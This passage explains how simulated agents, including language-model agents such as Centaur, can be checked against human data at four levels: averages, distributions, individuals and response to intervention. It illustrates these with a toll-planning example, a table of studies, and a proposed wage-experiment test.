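The toll planner can compare her agents with people in four ways: the share of trips on the highway (averages), how much drivers differ in how often they use it (distributions), which drivers use it (individuals), and what changes when the toll begins (response to intervention). If 80% of trips are on the highway, the drivers may be the same people every day or different ones, which affects who pays the toll.

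| Study | Most demanding comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Osoba and colleagues | None for the learning agents | Higher reward than the ordinary agents |
| Mitsopoulos and colleagues | Loose resemblance to regional differences | No calibration to data |
| Qian and colleagues | Distribution of proposed trades | GPT-4o matched people's total but not their trades |
| Peng and colleagues | Individuals, and some experimental effects | Correlation of 0.20; missed effects in new experiments |
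| Binz and colleagues | Individuals' next choices, including in altered tasks | Better than specialised models in nearly all tasks |
| Namazova and colleagues | Response to a longer horizon | Centaur did not explore more |
| Saxena and colleagues | Distributions, and response to wage gaps | Decision models beat language models |

A model that predicts well at one level may not predict well at another. Centaur predicts individuals' next choices well but missed their response to a longer horizon. A model could also predict individual drivers badly but get their overall response to a toll right, if its errors cancel out. That would be good enough for a traffic forecast.

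The scoring method affects how humanlike an agent appears. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) scores an agent by the probability that a network trained on human data assigns to its behaviour. In one task, the agent must say whether the current item matches one from a few steps earlier. An agent that always answers "no match" scores better than people do, although it tells matches from non-matches no better than chance.

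The wage experiment could provide a stronger test of response to intervention. Some applicants could choose a flexible schedule, some a flexible number of hours, some work from home, and some a job that offered all three. A modeller could fit a utility agent to the three separate arrangements, add their values, and predict how much pay applicants would give up for the full package. A decision model could predict the same quantity from a description. The modeller could then compare both predictions with the choices of applicants who were offered the package to see which was closer.
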